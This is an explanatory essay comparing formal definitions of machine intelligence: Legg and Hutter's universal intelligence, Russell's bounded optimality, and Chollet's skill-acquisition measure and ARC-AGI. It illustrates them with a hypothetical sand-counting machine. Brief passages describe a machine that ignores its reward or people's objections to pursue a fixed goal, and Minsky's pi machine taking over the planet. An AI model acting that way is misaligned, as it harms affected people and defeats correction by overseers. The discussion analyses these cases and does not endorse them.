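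The same is true of the paired-systems test. E contains environments that reward a machine for each grain counted, which favour the fixed counter, and environments that reward it for the residents' welfare, which favour the revising counter. Which machine scores higher overall depends on the weight given to each pattern of reward. E also contains environments that reward a machine for stopping when someone tells it that sand is worthless on Tuesdays, and these count towards the score in the same way.

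The fixed counter may not lose any reward. Suppose it works out that its owners will lend more equipment to machines that score well. It can then collect shells now so that it can count more sand later, and since it plans well, it may earn as much as an agent that cares only about reward. If the two always act alike, they get the same score, because π describes only what an agent does after each history, not why. The match may not last, because the fixed counter will ignore the reward if it sees that doing so would let it count more sand. Its score would then drop because its behaviour had changed, even though its final goal was the same.

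Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They say that understanding, consciousness and emotion matter to their measure only so far as they affect performance. The same presumably applies to the ability to judge ends. It could raise an agent's score in an environment that rewarded sound moral advice, but an agent could give excellent advice there without ever following it.

### Agents that ignore reward

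*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the range of rewards to −1 through 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward becomes an equal punishment and each punishment an equal reward. Alexander and Hutter show how to build a reference machine on which an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity. Every program on it begins with a keyword that sets whether the machine reverses the rewards. They regard this symmetry as removing a bias, since positive numbers stand for reward only by convention.

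On such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because it loses in the mirror-image environment whatever it gains by luck in the original. The single-minded agent earns 0.8 where counting sand brings reward and −0.8 in the equally weighted environment where it brings punishment. The flexible agent can learn from the punishments and stop counting.

If neither counter's actions depend on reward, both score exactly zero, as does a machine that repeats a single action forever. The fixed counter keeps counting and the revising counter stops when it receives information about the harm, regardless of the reward. The revising counter does respond to observations, but Alexander and Hutter's proof covers any agent whose actions don't depend on rewards.

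Universal intelligence therefore differs from Bostrom's notion of intelligence as instrumental rationality, by which a superb sand counter is highly intelligent even if it has no interest in reward. Alexander and Hutter note that an agent that reliably seeks punishment gets a negative score, although this may take as much skill as seeking reward, just as getting every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every question right. Using the absolute value of Υ instead would, they say, fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis more closely. They consider the two measures equally valid, Υ for performance and its absolute value for the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme. But the absolute value only adds credit for seeking punishment, so a brilliant sand counter that ignores reward still scores zero.

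### Simplicity as a norm for belief

The clearest norm in Legg and Hutter's formula is its preference for simplicity. They justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an intelligence test would mark as wrong. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason in the simpler way to score better on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

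Legg and Hutter illustrate the norm with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note only if he answers "Yes". By the thirteenth round an intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but he doesn't know that the questioner will shoot him if he gives that answer in that round. A very dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Their norm is about what a player should expect on the evidence, and has no bearing on whether money is worth playing for.

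In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that the universe contains both simple and complex things, such as elementary particles and the galaxies they form.

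Legg and Hutter's formula is less vulnerable to the charge of vagueness, because Kolmogorov complexity is an exact definition of simplicity once someone has chosen a reference machine. The other objection is harder to answer, because the reasons Legg and Hutter give for using Occam's razor don't show that the world tends to be simple. They say that people generally consider it rational to use the razor and that intelligence tests reward its use.

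One defence of the razor avoids that claim. Dominitz and Manski quote a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to argue that a preference for simplicity is a good means to learning, whether or not the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski agree that simplicity can matter when comparing algorithms, but don't accept that it has any clear wider relevance to decisions. Sterkenburg's argument also supports a way of choosing hypotheses, not the claim that simple environments are more probable.

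Legg and Hutter have a partial mathematical reply. If infinitely many environments had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so to keep the total finite, every environment beyond some level of complexity must get very little weight. However, the weight does not have to halve with each additional bit of program length.

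Dominitz and Manski read Υ as an example of Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and maximizes expected welfare. Other rules need no probabilities. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, and minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. In decision theory, none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic set of possible states, without unfounded certainty and without discarding credible information.

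Dominitz and Manski propose replacing one norm for belief with another. The fixed counter could meet the new norm perfectly, since its beliefs about the residents, the beaches and the uselessness of the count are accurate. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that observers may find some preferences senseless or unethical, but write that decision theory "does not question preferences".

### Reward over time

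Adding up reward also requires deciding how much early reward matters compared with late reward, and this can change which agent is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 cycles, the explorer is ahead by about 936 to 900.

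Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed proportion for every cycle of delay. If a reward keeps 95% of its value per cycle, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition, and each discount rate would give a different one. They therefore require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite without discounting, and each environment's time preference is built into its rewards.

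The time preference in an environment can be arbitrarily strange. E contains environments that reward comfort on six days of the week and give no reward for it on the seventh, and an agent that plans well there has no reason to avoid pain on that day. Parfit thinks such a pattern of concern is open to rational criticism, and his example is a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Legg and Hutter's requirement only determines how to score an agent, and an agent that adopts the pattern gets full marks.

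### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity, K, depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this makes the choice of machine fairly harmless for prediction, where a switch changes the number of errors only by a constant. But switching machines can change the ranking of agents.

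Suppose a third agent in the toy case only collects shells, earning 0 in the sand environment and 0.8 in the shell environment. It scores 0.10, half as much as the single-minded sand counter. On a machine that needs 3 bits for the sand environment and 2 for the shell environment, the two agents swap scores. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change like this, but they expect switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

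*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much can depend on the choice of weights. It describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter then construct weights that make this environment very probable. An AIXI that uses these weights keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and so it never learns that departing from the policy would not have ended its rewards. Under ordinary weights, this AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

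Leike and Hutter's proofs use discounting and a wider class of environments than Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper. They also use machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, so the results don't show that switching between sensible machines would much change which agents count as intelligent. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Alexander and Hutter are less worried about this, and suggest that different machines could measure different kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one would pick a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs.

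Their suggestion also offers a way to bring good ends into the formula. An evaluator could pick a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that reward protecting people. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, any measure based on a weighted average of performance is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in one particular environment. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a single reward scheme. If the evaluator chose it well, the highest-scoring agents would be very good at protecting people.

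Such an agent still wouldn't need to judge its ends. It could have a built-in goal of protecting people, or it could protect them only to get more equipment for counting sand. Either way, it could score as well as an agent that had thought carefully about what was worth doing, because the evaluator had already done that thinking when choosing the machine.

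## Bounded optimality, where the designer supplies the measure of success

AIXI gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence, but no computer can run it. Stuart Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that a real machine could satisfy. In *Defining Intelligence*, a 2017 piece for the website Edge, he describes intelligence as "the ability to act successfully". In his view, thinking correctly and learning quickly matter because they help a machine choose actions likely to achieve its objectives. But a real machine has limited memory and can do only so much computing before the world changes, so Russell had to work out what success could mean under those limits.

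### Four conceptions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four properties that researchers might try to give an intelligent system.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, based on its beliefs and the information it has so far, so it doesn't have to know everything. But working out the best action takes time, and the right moment to act may pass before the agent finishes. Russell points out that nobody can maximize utility even on a chessboard, which is tiny and simple compared with the rest of the world.

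A program has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating, however long that takes. A chess program that searched every possible continuation would qualify, although it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move and so lose on time in a tournament. Much early work in artificial intelligence aimed at this kind of rationality and then looked for ways to speed the programs up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are a poor starting point for finding the best programs that run fast enough, though they admit that they haven't proved it.

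The mathematician I. J. Good described metalevel rationality in 1971 as maximizing expected utility while "taking into account deliberation costs", such as the time spent thinking. A chess program with this property would examine exactly the lines of play that led to the best move it could find in the time allowed. But choosing which lines to examine is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Rough approximations still work well. Russell used one to control search in chess programs, on the principle that it isn't worth planning how to exploit a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make.

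Bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead of single actions or calculations. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal for the machine, even if nobody knows how to write it. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz was already using the term in 1987, and his *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* lists bounded optimality among the desirable properties of a reasoner with limited resources. Russell and Subramanian turned the idea into a formal definition:

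l* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), taken over every program l that machine M can run

- M is the machine, including its speed and memory.
- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs program l, including any delay while it computes.
- E is the class of environments the machine may face, with a probability for each.
- U is the performance measure, a function that gives a number to each possible history of the environment.
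- V is the average value of U over those environments.
- l* is a program with the highest V, and "argmax" means the choice that makes V as large as possible.

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, each with its own reward. Russell and Subramanian instead let the designer choose both the environment E and the measure of success U. They write that U "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment", and that it defines the designer's problem. A machine may contain a representation of U, but it doesn't have to. Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, and leave open whether it thinks at all.

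### Deadlines and the mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian prove that they can construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of decision rules, each with a known running time and average quality. It runs some of them in sequence, and when time runs out it acts on the best answer it has.

If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after that deduction. An unpredictable deadline can make it worth running a quick rule before a slower one, so that the machine has an answer ready if the deadline comes early. For example, a quick rule might take 2 seconds and have quality 0.2, a medium rule 5 seconds and 0.5, and a slow rule 7 seconds and 0.7. The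 deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine gets a signal when it arrives. Running the quick rule and then the medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because there is a 50% chance that only the quick answer is ready and a 30% chance that both are. The slow rule alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium rule alone is also worth 0.25, so running the quick rule first brings no net gain in this example.

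Russell and Subramanian's main example is a simulated machine that reads postcodes and drops letters into bins. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to deal with each one before the next arrives. The designer's measure of success, U, is 1 for a letter in the correct bin and 0 for a letter in the wrong bin, with a separate value for rejecting a letter. The machine can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Russell and Subramanian compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network, and with two rules of thumb for choosing a single network. Both the best sequence and the best single network did best at around six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better than the single network without any extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

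The result depends on several simplifications, such as accurate estimates of each network's quality and a known distribution of arrival times. Finding the exact best program for a more complicated machine is likely to be very hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors much as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program has this property if there is a fixed number k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program on a machine k times faster, or with k times the memory, does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Roughly, such a program needs only better hardware to match the best program on the original machine, though Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is of little use if k is enormous.

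They also construct a "universal" program that works under many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three rules above, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the quick rule for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the slow rule for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times faster, the quick answer is ready after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the quick-then-medium sequence's on the original machine.

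This universality covers only differences in timing. Russell and Subramanian require all the performance measures in the family to rank the possible actions in the same order. A universal mail sorter can therefore handle busy and quiet days, but it won't serve both a post office and a saboteur who wants the letters in the wrong bins.

### How the best program changes with U

A bounded-optimal program is best only for a particular U. Suppose that the machine counting sand on Boracay has enough memory for a detailed map of the sand or a detailed map of the houses beside the beach, but not both. A designer is choosing among three programs:

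| Program | Use of memory | Buckets of sand counted per day | Houses left undamaged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Sand map only | 900 | 4 |
| Split | A rough map of each | 600 | 8 |
| Guard | House map only | 100 | 10 |

Sweep is the best of the three if U is the number of buckets counted, and Guard is the best if U is the number of undamaged houses. A designer who thought each undamaged house was worth 100 buckets would choose Split, which scores 1,400 against 1,300 for Sweep and 1,100 for Guard. A vandal who wanted as many damaged houses as possible would choose Sweep. All these designers can apply the definition correctly, and the definition gives them no grounds for preferring one U to another.

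The paired-systems test gives the same kind of result. The fixed counter does better than the revising counter if U is the number of grains counted, and worse if U is the residents' welfare. It does not lose credit for ignoring a good reason in either case.

When memory is limited, the ability to judge ends can make a machine do worse by the designer's measure. The revising counter has to use some of its memory to consider whether counting is worthwhile. Suppose U is the number of grains counted and nobody ever gives the machine a reason to stop. A program that used that memory for a better map of the sand could then count more grains. The best program for counting sand would therefore have no machinery for judging ends, unless that machinery helped it count.

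Under a different U, the same machinery might be useful. A designer who cared about the residents but couldn't foresee every way of harming them might do best with a program that recognizes new kinds of harm and stops. The designer would already have decided that the residents matter, and the program would need something like the revising counter's sensitivity for the same reason that Guard needs a map of the houses.

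Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent with too small a program would have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances changed. Such an agent might eventually replace every line of its code, including any statement of its goal. The designer's measure of success, U, would still determine whether each rewrite was an improvement.

### What a limited machine ought to compute

Bounded optimality is normative in a stronger sense than a score for chess is, because it provides a standard for how a machine should use its time and memory. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Perfect rationality violates this principle by requiring a chess computer to find the best move every time, whereas bounded optimality by definition requires only a program that the machine can run. Russell goes further and argues that the idea of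 a rational action makes no sense for a limited system, because the system can't be required to do what it would calculate to be best if it has no time for the calculation. One can only ask which configuration of the system would do best on average.

A program doesn't choose its own configuration, so the "ought" seems to apply to the designer. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* similarly proposes that rationality is best understood as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. But designers are limited too. Bounded optimality requires the best program the machine can run, and perhaps no human could find that program. Russell and Subramanian joke, for example, that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

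The standard is also relative to the machine. A thermostat's simple chip might run the best program it can hold, while a supercomputer runs a brilliant program with one small inefficiency. The chip would be bounded-optimal and the supercomputer would not, though most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Comparing their values of V avoids this result if both face the same varied tasks, but that comparison measures the hardware as well as how well it is used. Wang starts from the same limits but treats coping with them as the essence of intelligence, and he allows a system's goals to change with experience.

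The obligation to run the best program depends on U, the designer's measure of success. The sand counter ought to run Sweep if the designer's aim is to count as much sand as possible. This doesn't imply that anyone ought to have that aim, and philosophers disagree about whether an aim that nobody has reason to pursue can create even a conditional "ought".

### Limited people and the value of inquiry

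Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to humans. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses it as a "realistic normative standard" for how people think, given the limits of their brains. Earlier psychologists had found that people regularly break the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths argue that some of these apparent errors may come from good use of limited time and attention.

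*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the standard formula. The best mental shortcut for a person in a given environment is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected value of the time and effort spent on thinking. Someone who visits every flat in town might find one worth 10 but use time and effort worth 6. If she takes the first acceptable flat, she might get one worth 8 and use time and effort worth 1. The second option is better, by 7 to 4. A researcher who ignored the time and effort of searching might wrongly conclude that she had chosen badly.

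The utility in this formula is the person's own "subjective utility" of the result. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could satisfy it. Under the formula, he shouldn't spend even a minute finding out how much a Tuesday operation will hurt, because the answer makes no difference to anything he currently cares about. The 2023 paper extends the approach to the goals that people set for themselves or their employees, but this doesn't involve judging ends. For example, a student who decides to write a page a day to finish her thesis has chosen an instrumental goal. The formula can help her decide whether a page a day is a good target, but it takes how much she values finishing as given.

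Lieder and Griffiths also note that some apparent biases can be explained if people in experiments have different goals from those the experimenter intended. Allowing for this can correct an unfair judgement of someone's reasoning, but it also gives researchers considerable freedom, since almost any behaviour is good reasoning for someone with suitable goals. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what people want before they can conclude that people are using their minds well.

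The philosopher David Thorstad gives a different account of limited reasoners. His book *Inquiry Under Bounds* is about how people with limited resources should decide what to "prefer, intend, or believe", so preferences are among the things a person can inquire into. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, on The Brains Blog, Thorstad treats inquiry as a kind of act and sets two conditions for an act to be rational. The act must promote the most value, which he suggests judging by expected value on the person's evidence, and the person must do it in response to the reasons that make it right.

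Thorstad thinks that health, wealth, knowledge and understanding, among other things, may be valuable for their own sake, and not only because someone wants them. This affects what deserves a reasoner's attention. In a later post in the same series, Thorstad says that a good theory should recommend thinking slowly about important matters and quickly about less important ones, other things being equal. For a sand counter whose only goal is its count, a resource-rational analysis would recommend spending a week learning to distinguish sand from crushed shell and no time on whether to leave the residents alone. On Thorstad's account, if the residents' lives matter more than the count, the machine has its priorities wrong.

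Thorstad's second condition also separates the two counters. The fixed counter may investigate the harm to the residents thoroughly, but only to predict how they will interfere. Even if that is the right investigation to make, the machine isn't making it for the reasons that make it right. If stopping would promote more value, continuing to dig fails the first condition too. So the fixed counter rates lower on Thorstad's account because of how it responds to reasons.

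Thorstad's account doesn't make judging ends part of intelligence, because he is defining rationality, which Bostrom deliberately kept separate from intelligence. Thorstad also assesses an inquiry separately from the attitudes it produces. Someone can investigate a question impeccably and still form an irrational preference, or investigate it carelessly and form a rational one. His account of good inquiry therefore doesn't by itself settle which final goals a rational being would have. A follower of Williams would add that the reasons Thorstad relies on apply to the sand counter only if something in its existing motivations could lead it to them.

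### Russell's revision of the standard model

Russell later came to think that researchers were building machines around the wrong kind of objective. In the 2017 piece, he worries about extremely competent machines whose solutions to the objectives we give them turn out to be something we don't want, rather than machines that become conscious and evil. His examples are King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and Marvin Minsky's machine that is told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and takes over the planet to do it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people should be absolutely sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

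All of these machines could be intelligent by Russell's standards. The pi machine may run the best possible program for its U, and the mistake lies in the choice of U. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell keeps the definition of intelligence but changes what he thinks engineers should build. Machines are intelligent, he writes, to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He calls building such machines and giving them fixed objectives the "standard model". He wants engineers to build beneficial machines instead, meaning machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.

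In his proposal, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its main source of information about them is human behaviour, including what people choose as well as what they say.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people correct it. Suppose a sand counter estimates a 60% chance that digging up a beach would be worth 10 to the people concerned, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −12. Digging at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, which is better than the 0 it would get by switching itself off. But if it asks first, and people stop it whenever they would dislike the result, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain the digging was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that asking has little downside and that people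 know what they want. If they often gave the wrong answer, a confident machine might do better to ignore them.

This proposal easily fits the definition of bounded optimality. The designer sets U to the satisfaction of human preferences, so the best program is good at finding out what those preferences are. Of the four ways a system can be related to an end, this is the one in which the system infers the end from evidence. The machine's beliefs about what people want can change completely while its final goal, satisfying people's preferences, stays the same.

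The residents of Boracay are people, so a machine of this kind would take their suffering into account even if its owner didn't. It might stop digging as promptly as the revising counter, but it would do so because the residents' preferences outweighed the owner's. It would continue if nearly everyone strongly wanted the digging and the residents had been persuaded to want it too. A machine that responded to reasons about ends could assess whether those preferences were worth satisfying. If the Tuesday man asked for the more painful operation on a Tuesday, a machine with an exact model of his preferences would book it for him.

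Wishes and reasons differ less if "preferences" means what people would want after full and careful reflection. To predict that, a machine would have to work out which facts would change their minds, and it might detect objections to their aims before they did. If Williams is right about reasons, good evidence about a person's reflective wishes is also good evidence about her reasons. Parfit would reply that she could deliberate flawlessly and still want something worthless. On either view, the machine is learning about her reasons, and it need not determine whether it has any reason of its own to serve human preferences.

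Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. Someone who loses at chess usually didn't want to lose, so a machine that learns from people has to allow for their limitations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions for robotics and control* (2021) recommends resource-rational models of people for this. The woman who took the first acceptable flat might not care much about flats, or she might care a great deal and find searching exhausting. Her choice alone doesn't show which, and a machine offering to search for her should act very differently in the two cases.

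*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions a deeper difficulty in aligning machines with people, which is that people may not have rational preference structures at all. If the Tuesday man's preferences flip at midnight, more evidence will only confirm that he wants different things at different times. The machine needs some way of deciding which wish to satisfy, and neither wish provides one. Russell faces a similar choice in *Human Compatible* over people who enjoy the suffering of others. Drawing on the economist John Harsanyi, he suggests that designers could reasonably have machines give such preferences less weight or none. Designers who do this judge, before the machine starts learning, which ends deserve to be satisfied.

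## Skill-acquisition efficiency, where the tester supplies the tasks

A chess program that can only play chess can still be bounded-optimal. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, denies that such a program is intelligent. He credits the intelligence to the engineers who worked out how to play chess and wrote down the result, and he considers their program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

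### How to buy skill

In a person, skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence, because people have to learn the game and probably do so with abilities they could also use for many other things. A machine can become skilled without such abilities, and Chollet describes two ways its developers can "buy" the skill.

Developers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge, as the engineers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying training data. Chollet imagines a program with a table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, the program repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would generalize no better than before. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat top human players. Within days of its public release,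 players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Aguilera Briones found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 would be enough to conclude that AGI had already arrived under a performance-based definition, but not under Chollet's.

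### The definition term by term

In Chollet's formal account, a task presents situations, such as positions on a chessboard, and includes a scoring function, which gives each response a number and may also return feedback. The intelligent system writes a "skill program" to respond to the situations, and rewrites it as feedback comes in. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system in this sense, and the chess network it produced would be a skill program. When training ends, the tester freezes the last program and tries it on new situations. The program's skill is its average result over all such trials.

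The intelligence of a system is then:

I = average of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)] over every task in the scope, where the sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system to sufficient skill

- The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to measure the system.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. Chollet calls this threshold subjective.
- ω (omega) is the task's weight, the value that the evaluator places on reaching that level.
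- C is a curriculum, the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. Curricula that end in failure add nothing, so a system that learns a task only half the time loses about half the credit.
- GD is generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1. Given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training, one may still need more information to write the shortest program that solves the task. GD is that missing information as a fraction of the solution's length.
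- P stands for priors, the fraction of the shortest solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- E is experience. At each step of training, one counts the relevant information that is still new to the system, then adds up the steps and divides by the length of the shortest solution.

Chollet measures all these lengths by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, but he treats simplicity differently. In one of his examples, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program that labels a number "true" if it is greater than 0 fits both points. If the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true", that program fails, but a longer one that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. When the simplest program that fits the training data also passes the test,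 GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

For example, two machines learn to tell grains of sand from crushed shell. The shortest program that does this well enough is 1,000 bits long. Each machine starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge, and the lessons contain another 100. The quick learner absorbs the lessons the first time. The slow learner needs them nine times, and because the material is still new to it each time, its experience totals 900 bits. Both machines have to supply the remaining 800 bits by generalizing, so GD is 0.8 for each.

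If the weight and the threshold are both 1, and both machines are certain to succeed, the quick learner scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4 and the slow learner scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.8. The quick learner is five times as intelligent on this task, although the two finish with the same skill.

Doubling the task's weight would double both scores and leave their ratio unchanged. With more than one task, the weights can change which machine scores higher. Suppose the machines also learn to spot cracks in house walls, where the slow learner needs only 300 bits of experience and the quick learner needs 900.

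| Machine | Sand task | House task | Average, both weights 1 | Average, house weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick with sand | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Slow with sand | 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Neither machine has changed between the last two columns. The evaluator has decided that houses matter more.

### Whose ends the score reflects

Chollet acknowledges that the task weights define a "subjective frame of reference", and writes that anyone who wants to measure human-like intelligence should give high weights to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks that don't. The ends in his definition therefore come from both each task's scoring function, which determines what counts as doing well, and the evaluator, who decides which tasks count and how much.

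Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who wanted a single scale for every possible agent. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so tests would reveal something like general fitness, but the human body is not adapted to the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is just as specialized. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. He concludes that aiming at universal intelligence is unsound, and that researchers should measure machines against people, on tasks within human reach. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

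His point about skill that comes from built-in knowledge also applies to universal intelligence. In the toy case with sand and shell environments, the flexible agent scored 0.25. A machine with both solutions built in could score nearly 0.375 without learning anything except which environment it was in. Legg and Hutter could reply that their full measure covers infinitely many environments, too many for every solution to be built in, and that a slow learner already loses reward while it learns. But most of the weight falls on simple environments, and their measure never lowers an agent's score for what it knew at the start.

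Chollet's definition gives no credit for judging ends in the paired-systems test, which assumes that the fixed counter and the revising counter learn equally well. If neither is told about the residents during training, they write equally good counting programs from the same experience, and they tie. They tie even if the revising counter is told about the residents the next day and gives up counting, because the tester evaluates only the frozen program, which keeps counting without the machine that wrote it.

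If the news arrives during training, the revising counter may write a program that leaves the beaches alone. If the scoring function rewards an accurate count, that program falls below the threshold and scores nothing, as if the machine had been unable to learn. A scoring function that rewarded protecting the residents would favour the revising counter, but the tester would then have supplied the judgement. Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to write highly skilled programs, and says he does "not attempt to model why" it should pursue that goal.

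A tester could include tasks that call for moral judgement, such as sorting projects into those worth continuing and those not. But as with moral advice under Legg and Hutter's measure, the fixed counter could earn full credit for the sorting and keep digging. If engineers give a machine detailed knowledge of which projects harm people, the formula counts that knowledge as priors for this task and scores the machine lower than one that reached the same skill with less built-in help. That makes sense as a way to measure learning, but it is a poor way to choose a machine that cares about the residents.

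Chollet writes that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts, that his isn't the "one true" definition, and that he isn't seeking broad consensus. He wants to give researchers a target that leads towards more flexible machines. So he can leave judging ends out of his definition without denying that it belongs to intelligence in some other sense.

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) examines Chollet's definition in a dialogue between an author and his former student. The author doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. He mentions critics who ask whether the definition captures creativity or emotional intelligence. He also quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who thinks that an intelligent machine needs a model of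 the world and flexible behaviour, and that its designers would have to make a deliberate effort to give it motivations. On Hawkins's view, as on Chollet's, a machine can be fully intelligent before anyone decides what its goals should be. Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for a comment, and Valiant replied that Chollet has a model but hasn't said which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

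Gurevich also criticizes the mathematics. If a solution is 100 bits long in one programming language and only 1 bit is missing after training, GD is 0.01. In another language, all such lengths might be a million bits greater, and GD would be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. The fivefold gap between the sand learners would remain, because both their scores would rise by the same factor. But a trivial task could now contribute as much as a hard one. Agreeing on a language in advance avoids this problem, but even then, no program can approximate the lengths to within any fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the formalism can inspire Chollet's approach but isn't its real foundation. In practice, researchers test the idea with puzzles.

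### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To limit the advantage of built-in knowledge, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge he considers innate in people, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle is unique, and he kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

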